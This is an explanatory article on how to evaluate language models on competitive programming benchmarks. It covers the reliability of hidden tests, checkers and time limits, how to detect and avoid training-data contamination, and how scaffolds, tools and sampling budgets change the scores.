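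A problem set also leaves less room for improvement when a system may try repeatedly. Ficek and colleagues' general-purpose Ultra-CC system scored 50.7% on the IOI 2025 problems with one attempt and 502 out of 600 points, or 83.7%, after five rounds of feedback and resubmission. The table leaves out the leading laboratories' closed models, which probably score closer to the maximum. The published AetherCode paper dates from September 2025, so its top score of 35.5% doesn't show how hard the set is for newer models.

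Difficulty labels go out of date quickly, and an evaluator can't rely on the scores in the paper that introduced a benchmark. A simple precaution is to first run the strongest and weakest systems on a few dozen problems from each level. A level where both systems solve every problem, or neither solves any, won't help compare them.

### Tests that let bad programs through

A score is only as reliable as its hidden tests, and most contest sites keep these tests secret. USACO is one of the few contests that publish them. Codeforces shows its tests after a contest but, according to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), cuts off those longer than about 400 characters. A test containing a list of 200,000 numbers is far over that limit, so a data set copied from the site lacks the large tests that catch slow programs.

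DeepMind's researchers measured how often weak tests let bad programs through in CodeContests, the data set they had collected for AlphaCode. They picked 50 problems that a small version of the system had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each. With an average of 12.4 tests per problem, 62% of the accepted programs were wrong and another 26% were too slow, so 88% should have failed. The team then created more tests by altering existing inputs, for example by adding one to a number or swapping two characters, and dropped the problems that still had too few. With about 204 tests per problem, 4% of the accepted programs were wrong and another 42% were too slow, so 46% should still have failed. Slow programs probably kept passing because altering a short input produces another short input, which even a slow program can process in time.

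These percentages come from 50 programs each, so 4% is just two programs. They are also worse than they would be in an ordinary evaluation, because the system wrote up to a million programs for each problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass the tests. CodeContests was not unusual, since the same check found that 60% of accepted programs on APPS and 30% on HumanEval were wrong.

More tests usually catch more wrong solutions. *OJBench* (2025) reports that scores fell for every model, including the strongest reasoning models, as the number of tests rose. But the number of tests is a poor guide to their quality, because many tests of the wrong kind can miss an error that one good test would catch. The count is also ambiguous, since one test file often bundles many small cases. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) found this format in 439 of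 its 500 problems.

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a slow program that random tests would miss. The input is a tree, a network that branches out from a root like a family tree, and the program must add up the distances from every node to the root. A simple program walks up to the root from each node in turn. In a random tree with 200,000 nodes, a typical walk takes around a dozen steps, so the program needs a few million steps and finishes almost at once. If the tree is a single long chain, the average walk takes 100,000 steps and the total is 20 billion. The program would be too slow to pass that test, however many random trees it had passed.

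Researchers describe the quality of a test set by its true positive rate, the share of correct programs that pass, and its true negative rate, the share of incorrect programs that fail. DeepMind instead measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which also depends on how good the model is.

Suppose the tests pass every correct program and 5% of the incorrect ones. A weak model writes 10 correct programs out of 100. The judge accepts those 10 and about 4.5 of the other 90, so the model scores 14.5% instead of 10%, and 31% of its accepted programs are wrong. A strong model writes 80 correct programs and scores 81%, with about 1% of its accepted programs wrong. Tests that miss errors therefore inflate a weak model's score more than a strong model's, which makes the gap between them look smaller than it is.

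Measurements by He and colleagues follow this pattern. They took 1,253 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder, had three language models write ten programs for each, and got the true verdicts from the official tests or judges. They also used human submissions to 800 Codeforces problems. They then judged the same programs with three sets of home-made tests: those of TACO, an older collection whose tests came straight from a language model, those of CodeContests, and their own, HardTests. For the hardest problems, the table shows the share of programs accepted by each set that were wrong.

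| Who wrote the programs | TACO tests | CodeContests tests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 82% | 89% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66% | 76% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 42% | 18% |
| Humans | 38% | 43% | 36% |

He et al. attribute small models' poor results to their tendency to write correct but slow code. Timeouts made up 30.0% of the failures among the models' programs and 14.9% among the human ones. Slow code is probably part of the reason, but the arithmetic above would produce a similar slope even if all the programs had the same kinds of mistakes.

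Across all difficulty levels, 21% of the human programs that HardTests accepted were wrong, slightly more than TACO's 19%. But TACO's tests also rejected 19% of the correct human programs, while HardTests rejected 7%.

### Tests that reject good programs

Rejecting correct programs is a serious fault too, and it is harder to notice because a low score on a hard benchmark looks normal. One cause is a test input that breaks the problem's rules. If the problem allows only positive numbers and a random change to a test input turns a 1 into a 0, two correct programs may behave differently, and the test may reject one of them.

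*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) checked the 122 problems in the CodeContests test set that came with Python solutions. On 35 of them, solutions that the data set labels as correct failed the tests. A model can pass such a problem only if its program happens to produce the particular output the tests expect.

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined the whole data set. A language model wrote a validator for each problem, a program that checks whether an input obeys the rules in the statement. Only 67.1% of CodeContests' 1.18 million generated tests passed. The paper also ran 1.72 million human submissions with known verdicts on 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of those problems, the tests accepted at most a tenth of the correct programs. This is surprising, because DeepMind's team had kept an altered input only if 30 correct programs gave the same output for it.

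The second cause that Wang and colleagues give, that CodeContests has no checkers for problems with several right answers, may explain part of the discrepancy. Suppose a program must order tasks 1, 2 and 3 so that task 1 comes before task 3. The orders 1 2 3, 1 3 2 and 2 1 3 are all valid. If the stored answer is 1 2 3, a judge that compares text will reject the other two. Listing every valid answer is impractical, because ten tasks with no conditions have more than 3.6 million orders. A checker instead confirms that each task appears once and that the conditions hold.

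According to Wang and colleagues, such problems make up about a quarter of Codeforces, and 25.4% of the problems in HardTests need a special checker. Even a problem with one right answer may need some leniency, for example to accept 0.333333 and 0.3333334 as the same number.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, found a simple way to spot problems with several valid answers. They ran three different accepted solutions on the same inputs and checked whether the outputs disagreed. This can miss a problem, since all three solutions may use the same textbook algorithm and produce the same answer. A phrase in the statement such as "print any of them" is a useful second clue.

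An evaluator can leave out problems that allow more than one correct answer, as *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* did, or write custom checkers for them, as ICPC-Eval did for 12 problems. Leaving them out is easier but removes tasks in which the program has to construct something, not just compute a number. The worst choice is to keep them and compare the output text with a single expected answer. According to Wang and colleagues, the USACO benchmark has no custom checkers, so a correct program could fail there on any of these problems.

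### Time limits for Python and C++

A correct method can also fail because of the programming language. Suppose a computer carries out a billion simple steps a second in C++ and 20 million in Python. A problem's intended solution takes 450 steps for each of 200,000 numbers, or 90 million in all. It runs in about 0.09 seconds in C++ but 4.5 seconds in Python, just over the 4 seconds that USACO allows. The naive solution takes 20 billion steps, which need 20 seconds in C++ and almost 17 minutes in Python. With a Python limit of 10 seconds, the intended solution would pass and the naive one would still fail by a wide margin.

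Shi and colleagues required Python and banned outside libraries, which rules out the usual packages for fast arithmetic. Their Python reference solutions prove that every problem can be solved within its limits, but not how much time is left over. Hadhoud and colleagues reported their main results in C++ and found that Python generally did worse. Unless the test is specifically about Python, it is safer to let the model write C++. Otherwise, the evaluator should set a separate limit for each language, based on how long known good solutions take.

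The computer's workload can also affect whether a program passes. A program that takes 1.8 seconds on an idle machine may exceed a 2-second limit when fifty others are running beside it. Wang and colleagues avoided this by giving each running program two dedicated processor cores.

### Tests written by language models

Since official tests are scarce, many builders now have a language model write tests, and the results depend heavily on what they ask it to produce. He et al. first had GPT-4o write ten inputs per problem directly. On the hardest problems, 92% of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B programs that passed these tests were wrong. Next they had GPT-4o write generators, small programs that print random inputs of the right form, and the share of wrong programs among those that passed fell to 52%. It fell to 44% with a last group of generators, for which GPT-4o had to describe some plausible faulty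 solutions and then produce inputs that would break them. The first drop was large because a model can't reliably type out a list of 200,000 numbers, but it can write a ten-line program that prints one.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues used the weaker method. They asked the model to list difficult inputs, including edge cases and inputs that made full use of the input limits. This produced 13,691 tests for 260 problems, or about 53 each. Many slow programs probably still pass tests of this kind.

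A good set of generators covers several kinds of input. *AutoCode* (2025) uses three: every possible small input, large random and extreme inputs, and inputs with a special structure that makes slow programs time out, like the chain in the tree problem. Wang and colleagues' model wrote one generator per problem with about 20 settings, and the validator sent faulty inputs back for correction. The true positive and true negative rates both reached 90% on over 80% more problems in their set, with 25 tests per problem, than in CodeContests, with 101.

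The model that writes the test inputs should never also write the expected outputs. He et al. got the outputs by running up to eight human solutions on every input, and they required two of the solutions to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The whole process cost about 23 cents per problem in OpenAI fees.

Validators and checkers written by a model also need checking. Wang and colleagues state that 100% of their tests are valid, but this means only that the tests passed the same system's validators. They acknowledge that they cannot automatically detect when a validator misses one of a problem's rules. *CodeHacker* (2026) re-examined 2,000 of their problems using refined validators and checkers to avoid false verdicts from the original ones.

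### Checking the judge before the run

Before relying on any model's score, the evaluator has to check that the judge gives the right verdict on programs already known to be good or bad. For the range-sum problem from the previous section, the judge should accept a program that uses prefix sums with large integers. It should reject one that adds up every range from scratch, which is too slow, and one that stores the prefix sums in 32-bit integers, which overflow on large sums.

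| Test input | Good program | Repeated adding | 32-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 numbers up to 1,000 | pass | pass | pass |
| 200,000 numbers up to 1,000, questions about stretches of 10 | pass | pass | pass |
| 200,000 numbers up to 1,000, questions about the whole list | pass | too slow | pass |
| 3 numbers of one billion each, one question about all three | pass | pass | wrong answer |

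All three programs pass the first two tests and would pass a hundred more like them. The second test is as long as the rules allow, but the slow program still passes because every question concerns only ten numbers. The overflow shows up in a test with three numbers.

The full procedure for a benchmark runs as follows.

1. Collect known programs for every problem, in each language that the model may use. *AetherCode* required at least 5 correct and 20 incorrect human solutions per problem and gathered more than 30,000 in total. The incorrect ones should include fast programs with wrong answers, correct methods that are too slow, and programs that crash.

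2. Check the inputs. Every test, including the samples from the statement, must pass the validator. Feed the validator a few deliberately broken inputs too, to see that it rejects them.

3. Run the correct programs. All of them must pass. If one fails, compare its output with that of the others. A disagreement suggests an invalid input or a problem with several answers, and a timeout suggests a limit that is too tight for the language or the machine.

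4. Run the incorrect programs. Each must fail, and for the expected reason. If a program that is merely slow gets "wrong answer", the checker or the stored output is probably at fault.

5. Write new tests against the bad programs that survive. *AetherCode*'s builders hired 67 experienced competitors for this and continued until their tests accepted every correct program in the collection and rejected every incorrect one.

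6. Try the judge on bad programs that played no part in step 5. A perfect result on the others proves little, because the experts wrote tests to defeat those very programs. Even 20 rejections out of 20 fresh ones leave room for doubt: a test set that misses 14% of bad programs would achieve that about one time in 20.

7. Let a language model attempt the problems and read some of its accepted programs by hand, as DeepMind's researchers did. Ficek and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b for such a trial, and it exposed malformed statements, missing files and compiler trouble that the reference solutions had not revealed.

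8. Repair the problems that fail any of these checks or drop them, before looking at the scores of the systems under comparison.

Dropping problems is sometimes unavoidable. Zheng, Dong and colleagues excluded 111 problems because they could not get a reliable checker, and their set had shrunk from 571 problems to 260 once only complete contests remained. But hard problems are likely to fail these checks more often, because they tend to have complicated inputs and few known solutions, and losing them changes the difficulty mix. If cleaning the USACO benchmark removed 30 problems, all of them gold or platinum, the score of the system that solves only bronze and silver problems would rise from 72.6% to 223/277 = 80.5%. Evaluators should therefore report how many problems they removed from each division.

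## Keeping out problems the model has already seen

A judge's verdict doesn't show whether a model worked out its program or remembered it. A model that has read an accepted solution may reproduce it and pass every hidden test. Contamination means that the test problems or their solutions are in the model's training data, or in something the model can look up during the test.

Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles with one numerical answer each, provides an example of recall. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026), three inexpensive models wrote code for 992 of its problems. Some of the programs returned a fixed number without calculating anything. These numbers were correct 44.3% of the time for problems 1 to 100, which people discuss widely online, but only 0.1% of the time from problem 401 onwards. The later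 problems are also harder, but that explains little of the gap, because these programs did not calculate their answers.

### How old problems reach a model

Once a round ends on a contest site such as Codeforces, anyone can read the problem statements and contestants' programs, and copies spread to GitHub and elsewhere. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often store a solution without its problem statement. Searching the training data for the statement would then miss a problem whose solution the model had seen.

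The USACO benchmark is especially at risk of contamination. Shi and colleagues kept only the problems that had a full official analysis, on average about 1,100 words long, so every problem in the benchmark has a detailed public explanation of how to solve it. The version of GPT-4 they tested had a training cutoff of April 2023, late enough for most of the problems to be in its training data.

A model may also have seen a near-copy of a test problem. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (Baggio, Lunardi and colleagues, 2026) compared the 165 test problems of CodeContests with its 13,328 training problems and found that 81 of the test problems had at least one similar training problem. This count is rough because the software compared only the wording of the statements. Two problems about cows on a road can need different methods, and two problems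 that both need prefix sums can be worded very differently.

Some developers deliberately train on contest archives. Ficek and colleagues trained their models on a large curated collection of contest problems, partly by rewarding programs that passed the tests. The agent in *Solvita* (2026) learns from 8,017 problems, which its builders selected from 30,018 they had scraped from Codeforces, AtCoder and smaller sites. Human contestants also practise on old problems, so this isn't cheating, but an evaluator has to assume that an AI system may have practised on any problem in a public archive.

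Jha and Jha took their 315 test problems from the CodeContests training set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved fewer than three in ten of the hard ones, so a model won't necessarily solve a problem just because it could have trained on it.

Finally, a model with internet access can look up solutions or hints during the test. LiveCodeBench selects problems newer than a model's training data, but Zheng and colleagues note that this doesn't prevent such searches. Editorials often appear soon after a contest, so even a new problem may have a published solution by the day of the test.

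### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

The usual way to detect contamination is to compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this for GPT-4, whose announced cutoff was September 2021, in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*. They used almost 5,000 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023.

| Codeforces rating | Solved, up to September 2021 | Solved, from October 2021 |
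|---|---|---|
| 800–1100 | 81.4% | 11.7% |
| 1200–1600 | 43.7% | 0% |
| 1700–2400 | 11.4% | 0% |

Rising difficulty is unlikely to explain much of this, because each row compares problems that human contestants found about equally hard. Extra attempts helped little on the new problems. When GPT-4 had five attempts at each problem in the middle row, it solved 69.0% of the old ones at least once, but only 3.1% of the new ones.

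Roberts and colleagues looked for a more specific sign of contamination. If a model has learned solutions from the web, it should do better on problems that appear there more often, but only on those from before its training cutoff. They counted how often GitHub projects mentioned each Codeforces problem and adjusted for difficulty. Each step up on a logarithmic scale of mentions raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test by 4.5% for problems from before the cutoff, but made no difference for later ones. The effect is small, and the analysis probably overstates its statistical certainty by treating the tests for one program as separate trials, although they tend to pass or fail together. Still, without contamination, it is hard to explain why the effect disappears at the cutoff.

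*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) made the comparison routine. It scores each model only on problems from contests held after the model's published training cutoff, or after its release date if the developer hasn't published a cutoff. A fair comparison of several models has to use only problems from after the latest of their dates.

By May 2024, LiveCodeBench had 511 problems from contests held since May 2023, nearly all from AtCoder and LeetCode, a site for practising job-interview questions. The base version of DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but about 0% of those from September, the month the model was released. GPT-4o scored lower on problems from November 2023 onwards, the stated cutoff for its training data. Mistral's Codestral model solved 36.5% of problems from before the end of January 2024 and 28.3% of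 later ones.

The timing of these drops is strong evidence of contamination. The three models declined at different dates, whereas they should have declined at the same time if LeetCode had become harder. Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly level, which suggests that LeetCode material was more common in the training data or easier to memorise. GPT-4-Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no drastic drop on either site, so contamination also varies between models.

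Later results are more ambiguous. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the tasks from before its cutoff and 32.8% of the later ones in Java, and 35.8% and 21.6% in Scala. In OCaml and Haskell, which have less code online, its success rate stayed level. That fits contamination, but the scores in those languages were already low and could not have fallen much. In mathematics, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that all three models did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. For some other olympiads the difference was mixed or reversed, which contamination alone can't explain.

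A model's rating can also drop on newer problems for reasons other than having seen the older ones. Zheng and colleagues found that o4-mini-high's rating fell from above 2300 to around 1900 over a series of recent Codeforces rounds, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost almost 600 points. They suggest that problem-setters may have started choosing tasks that models are bad at, to deter contestants from cheating with AI. An evaluator should therefore check whether a drop coincides with the model's training cutoff, and whether models with other cutoffs drop at the same time.

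### The 36 new USACO problems

Shi and colleagues also tested their models on 36 USACO problems published after the training cutoffs, and none of the models solved any. This could mean that GPT-4's 8.7% score on the older problems came entirely from memory.

If instead the new problems were exactly as hard for GPT-4 as the old ones and it had one attempt at each, it would fail any one problem with probability 0.913, and all 36 with probability 0.913³⁶, or about 4%. Failing all 36 through bad luck is therefore unlikely but possible.

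The calculation also depends on the mix of divisions, because GPT-4 solved 19.1% of the old bronze problems and almost nothing above silver. The benchmark is 40% bronze. A USACO contest has 12 problems, three in each of four divisions, so the 36 problems may be three complete contests. If so, only nine were bronze and nine silver, and the chance of solving none is 0.809⁹ × 0.969⁹ × 0.998⁹, or about 11%.

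The other models' scores of zero add little evidence. Claude 3 Sonnet had solved 2.6% of the old problems, and at that rate it would fail all 36 new ones about 39% of the time by chance. GPT-3.5 had solved 0.6%, so it would fail all 36 about 81% of the time.

Shi and colleagues named three likely reasons for the result: USACO problems get harder every year, the models may have trained on the older ones, and the sample is small. The test can't separate these explanations or measure the effect of contamination. If memorizing problems had doubled GPT-4's score, so that its true rate was 4.35%, it would still solve none of the 36 about one time in five.

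A better version of the test would match old and new problems by division and by the share of human contestants who solved them. It would also include a model whose training cutoff is after the new problems were published. If that model did equally well on both sets while GPT-4 did badly on the new one, it would be less likely that GPT-4 did badly because the new problems were harder.

### Searching for copied text

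A developer with access to the training data can search it for the test problems. Searching for long identical passages is simple but misses paraphrases and translations, some of which a search by meaning can catch. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI chose Codeforces contests held after the cutoffs for both initial training and reinforcement learning, then ran a search by meaning as an extra check. Outside evaluators rarely have the training data, so they usually have to trust the developer's checks.

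They can compare a model's program with published solutions, but similarity is a poor guide in both directions. Correct programs for a standard problem look alike because they use the same algorithm. On the other hand, a model can remember what a program does without copying its text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the model OLMo-3-32B had trained on a function that identifies the brand of a credit card from its first digits. It later wrote a version that behaved the same on nine of ten inputs, with a text-overlap score of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. (Card prefixes are public facts, so the model may have learned them elsewhere.)

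Baggio and colleagues tried a statistical method called Min-K. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, and a text from its training data should contain few tokens with very low probabilities. Min-K therefore averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, for example the bottom 20%. A high average suggests that the model was trained on the text.

Baggio and colleagues applied this method to six models' best solutions to the 81 CodeContests problems with similar training problems, and most lines of code looked familiar. They acknowledge that this result is only an indirect signal. It is weak evidence of contamination because models assign high probability to code that models have just written, and many lines in any contest program are routine, such as those that read the input. The published algorithm also labels code as unseen when the score is high,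 which contradicts the paper's explanation of the method.

### Changing the problem

An evaluator who can't inspect the training data can change a test problem and compare the model's results on the two versions, for example by rewriting the story but keeping the task the same. In "The Lost Cow", Farmer John could become a robot looking for its charger, with the same rule for its movements. With a start at 3 and a target at 6, the answer would still be 9. A model that works out the solution should do equally well on both versions, while one that relies on having seen the original may do worse on the new one.

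*Beyond Retrieval* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) did this with 342 LiveCodeBench problems. A language model changed the names, stories and examples. People checked that the meaning was the same, and the researchers confirmed that programs that solved the originals also solved the rewritten versions. Gemini 3 Flash did worse on the rewritten problems in all five programming languages, both for contests from September 2024 to January 2025 and for those from January to April 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse only on the older group. Its steady score on the newer group suggests that the rewriting didn't make the problems harder in general.

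The other option is to keep the story and change the task. John could measure each leg from his current position instead of his starting point. The correct answer would then be 7. A model that recites the official solution prints 9 and fails. (GPT-4's faulty program from 2024, which made exactly this change by mistake, would pass.)

In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) automated this method for short programming exercises. They changed one piece of logic in each reference solution and had a new description written to match. Their index multiplies the relative drop in accuracy by the similarity between the model's new programs and the original solutions. For example, if a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the relative drop is 0.25. If the average similarity is 0.6, the index is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

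Because the index multiplies the two numbers, it stays low both for a model that reuses old code correctly and for one that fails in some new way. On the easier of two benchmarks, the index for one family of Qwen models fell from 0.07 for the smallest to zero for the largest, but on the harder one it remained substantial even for the largest. Zhang and colleagues stress that a high value doesn't prove that the original was in the training data, since a model may misread a small change in a familiar-looking task.

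For an existing contest set, rewriting a problem's story is a better check for prior exposure than changing the task, because it leaves the difficulty and the hidden tests almost unchanged. It can't detect exposure if the model can still match the underlying task to one it has seen. Changing the task may reveal that exposure, but it requires new tests and may make the problem easier or harder.

### Remedies and their costs

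Testing a model on problems it can't have seen is better than detecting contamination afterward, because nobody can say exactly how many points to subtract from a contaminated score.

| Remedy | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Date window | few usable problems, especially for new models | wrong cutoff dates, web access during the test |
| Deduplication | access to the training data | paraphrases and solutions stored without statements |
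| Private problems | outsiders can't check the score | leaks, including through earlier evaluations |
| Newly written problems | expert authors and testers | close resemblance to old problems |
| Prospective evaluation | waiting for a contest, with few problems and one chance | contact with the internet or human help during the run |

**Date windows** are the easiest remedy, but they soon leave a benchmark with few usable problems. *CurveShift* (2026) analysed LiveCodeBench results from 66 models. Keeping only problems newer than each model's release left about 15% of the results and 39 of the models. The sixth version of LiveCodeBench ends in April 2025, so it has no clean problems for a model with a later training cutoff. Date windows also give each model a different set of problems, and the mix of problems changes over time.

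Training cutoff dates can be unreliable. Zheng and colleagues found no published cutoff for 9 of their 20 models and used those models' release dates instead. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its cutoff. Researchers can also pick the wrong date, as in *AlgoSkill* (2026). Its 40 "post-cutoff" problems are newer than the oldest model's cutoff, so the newer models may have trained on them. The paper concedes that the gap between old and new models probably reflects both ability and exposure to the problems.

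**Deduplication** means removing test problems that match something in the training data, or removing the matching material before training. Only the developer can do either thoroughly. Benchmark builders sometimes add a "canary", a unique string that marks a file for developers to leave out of training. The benchmark BIG-bench had one in every file, but Roberts and colleagues report that parts of it still got into GPT-4's training data.

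**Private problems** can be useful even if they aren't fully secret. Hadhoud and colleagues chose contests that the big platforms don't host. They describe the risk that a model has already seen the problems as lower, not zero, because some of the statements may be online as PDFs or course materials. If a set is fully secret, readers have to trust the evaluator, and several groups may spend money on similar sets. Testing a closed model also means sending the problems to its developer's servers, so a set that was private for the first run may no longer be private for the next.

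**Newly written problems** take a lot of expert work. A Codeforces problem normally goes through a coordinator and at least two testers before a contest. *AutoCode* reduces this work by having a language model turn an old problem into a new one and write both a fast solution and a slow brute-force solution. Comparing the two solutions exposes many faulty problems. Human competitors in the top 0.3% judged some of the new problems good enough for a contest. But each new problem is based on an old one, and the method favours problems that the model writing them can solve.

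**Prospective evaluation** gives the strongest protection because the model could not have trained on the problems. The evaluator fixes the system before the problems are public and runs it during the contest, as Ficek and colleagues did at the 2026 IOI. *Solvita*'s rules for its Codeforces runs are a good example: no prompt changes, no manual corrections, and no credit for a program submitted after the contest closes. The evaluator still has to block or record the model's internet access.

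LiveCodeBench Pro saves each problem before any accepted solutions or editorials appear online. If a model is tested that same day, this protects against it having already seen them. But a model that finishes training a year later may have read all the solutions.

None of these remedies keeps familiar techniques out of new problems. Suppose a problem in next week's contest is to find the total rainfall between many pairs of dates in a list of 200,000 daily readings. Nobody has seen the problem, but anyone who knows prefix sums can solve it at once. A correct program shows that the model can recognise and apply a known method, but not that it could have invented one.

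Seeing related problems can raise a model's score substantially. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the two most similar problems from the rest of the USACO benchmark, with their solutions, its score rose from 8.7% to 14.3%. Baggio and colleagues found a smaller effect on CodeContests, where similar examples raised the average score of six models from 17.9% to 20.4%, or about two more problems out of 81.

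An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can solve typical contest problems has no reason to exclude problems that need only standard techniques, since those techniques are part of what contests test. To support a claim that the model can find new methods, the evaluator should ask experts to identify the problems that need more than a textbook technique, and should report the score on those problems separately.

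## Setting the agent's tools, attempts and computing budget

GPT-4 scored 8.7% on the USACO benchmark when it wrote programs without looking anything up or running any code. Shi and colleagues then changed those conditions but kept the same model, and their best set-up solved 20.2% of the problems. A score therefore measures the whole system, including the scaffold and computing budget as well as the model, so an evaluator has to fix and report every part.

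### Looking up solutions and trying again

One change was retrieval, in which the scaffold finds useful texts and adds them to the prompt. GPT-4 first wrote a draft solution. A search program then found the texts in a library whose words best matched the problem and the draft, and GPT-4 wrote its final program with those texts in the prompt. Shi and colleagues tried two libraries, a competitive programming textbook with 30 chapters and the benchmark's other 306 problems with their solutions.

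The other change was Reflexion, an existing method of self-correction. The scaffold ran GPT-4's program on the sample tests from the problem statement and showed GPT-4 the results, but never those of the hidden tests. GPT-4 then explained what had gone wrong and wrote a new version, up to three times. The score rose from 8.7% to 10.8% after one round and 12.3% after two, then stayed almost level, probably because once a program passes the samples, their results don't show why it would fail the hidden tests.

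| Help given to the model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 8.7% |
| Textbook | 2.0% | 10.3% |
| Reflexion | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| Similar problems | 5.5% | 14.3% |
| Textbook and similar problems | 6.8% | 12.5% |
| Textbook and Reflexion | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| Similar problems and Reflexion | 8.8% | 20.2% |
| All three | 7.5% | 18.1% |

More help did not always raise the score. Adding the textbook to the best combination lowered GPT-4's result by two points, perhaps because the prompt became too long. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from Reflexion but did much better when shown similar problems with solutions, so it could use worked examples even though it couldn't diagnose its own mistakes.

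The 20.2% corresponds to 62 solved problems: 44 bronze, 14 silver, 4 gold and no platinum. The same system would probably score a little lower on new problems. Shi and colleagues tried retrieving one, two, three or four similar problems and kept the number that scored best, but they chose it on the same 307 problems they used for the final score. USACO also sometimes reuses a story at two levels of difficulty. For a third of the problems that GPT-4 newly solved with retrieval, the library supplied a problem with the same story, and it might not contain one for a new contest.

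Baggio and colleagues raised six older models' average score from 17.9% to 20.4% by showing them similar solved problems. To check whether any longer prompt would help, they also tried random solved problems. The average fell slightly, to 17.3%, so the examples had to be relevant to help. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the six, solved 50 of its 81 problems without examples, 48 with random ones and 52 with similar ones. The study also reports that DeepSeek-R1's number theory rating jumped from 1604 to 2191, but with a net gain of two problems across all topics, that jump can't be based on many problems. Its ratings in data structures and combinatorics fell.

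Human hints changed the conditions most. In Shi and colleagues' tutoring experiment, GPT-4 solved 13 of 15 problems that it had failed with every method in the table. The 15 were mostly bronze problems, with one silver and one gold. The tutor could talk to the model as often as necessary. In each of three tries at a problem, the model could write up to five versions of its program but run only one. Some hints removed much of the difficulty. For "Hungry Cow", the tutor told GPT-4 not to use a heap, a structure for finding the smallest item quickly. For "Photoshoot", the tutor asked whether the model could calculate the number of steps directly from the order of the cows. The result shows how well GPT-4 could use expert help on mostly easy problems, and it isn't comparable with the 20.2%.

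### One model in several scaffolds

Scaffolds have since become much more powerful. *Solvita* tested the same models in several scaffolds on the 165 test problems of CodeContests. The scaffolds included two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, and AlphaCodium, an open-source scaffold that leads a model through planning, testing and repair. Solvita's own scaffold also searches for inputs that break the program before submitting it.

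| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None (one pass) | 40.0% | 44.8% |
| AlphaCodium | 60.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Code | 70.9% | 80.0% |
| Codex CLI | 81.8% | 70.3% |
| Solvita | 82.4% | 80.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 is ahead in three rows and GPT-5.4 in the other two. Each model does far better in its own company's agent than in the competitor's, so testing both only in Codex CLI would give the opposite ranking from testing both only in Claude Code. For GPT-5.4, the results with Codex CLI and Solvita differ by one problem.

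All these figures are pass@1, because every system submits one program per problem. But pass@1 doesn't include the programs a system writes and discards. Solvita can revise a program up to eight times before submitting it, while the one-pass model submits its first attempt.

A single tool can also affect the score. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small NVIDIA model with and without a Python tool, which it could use up to 100 times per problem. On LiveCodeBench Pro problems from the second quarter of 2025, the tool raised the model's score from 87.0% to 89.3% on the easy tier and from 27.6% to 36.8% on the medium tier. An evaluator who tested only the easy problems would conclude that the tool makes little difference.

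The limit on answer length, including the model's written reasoning, can also change the ranking. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, compared four models on the IOI 2025 problems under different limits. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B were ahead at short lengths. Qwen3-235B stopped improving at about 48,000 tokens, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b kept improving up to its maximum of 120,000 and finished first. An evaluator who sets a low limit to save money may therefore unintentionally change which model ranks first.

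### Many candidates, few submissions

The biggest gains at the IOI came from having a model write thousands of programs per problem. The contest accepts only 50 submissions per problem, so the scaffold has to select which programs to submit.

Suppose one in every 1,000 programs that a model writes for a problem is correct. If the model writes 5,000 programs, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If the scaffold submits 50 of them at random, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%.

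The scaffold improves the odds by discarding programs that don't compile or that fail the sample tests. If this removes 90% of the wrong programs and none of the five correct ones, about 500 candidates remain, and submitting 50 of them at random solves the problem about 41% of the time.

Clustering avoids wasting submissions on near-duplicates. The scaffold runs every remaining program on inputs the model generated and groups those with identical outputs. It then submits one program from a group before trying others from the same group. How well this works depends on the inputs. In the range-sum problem, a correct program and one that overflows on large sums land in the same group unless some input has a large sum. Samadi and colleagues found that more test inputs made the groups purer but also more numerous, which made it harder to cover them with 50 submissions.

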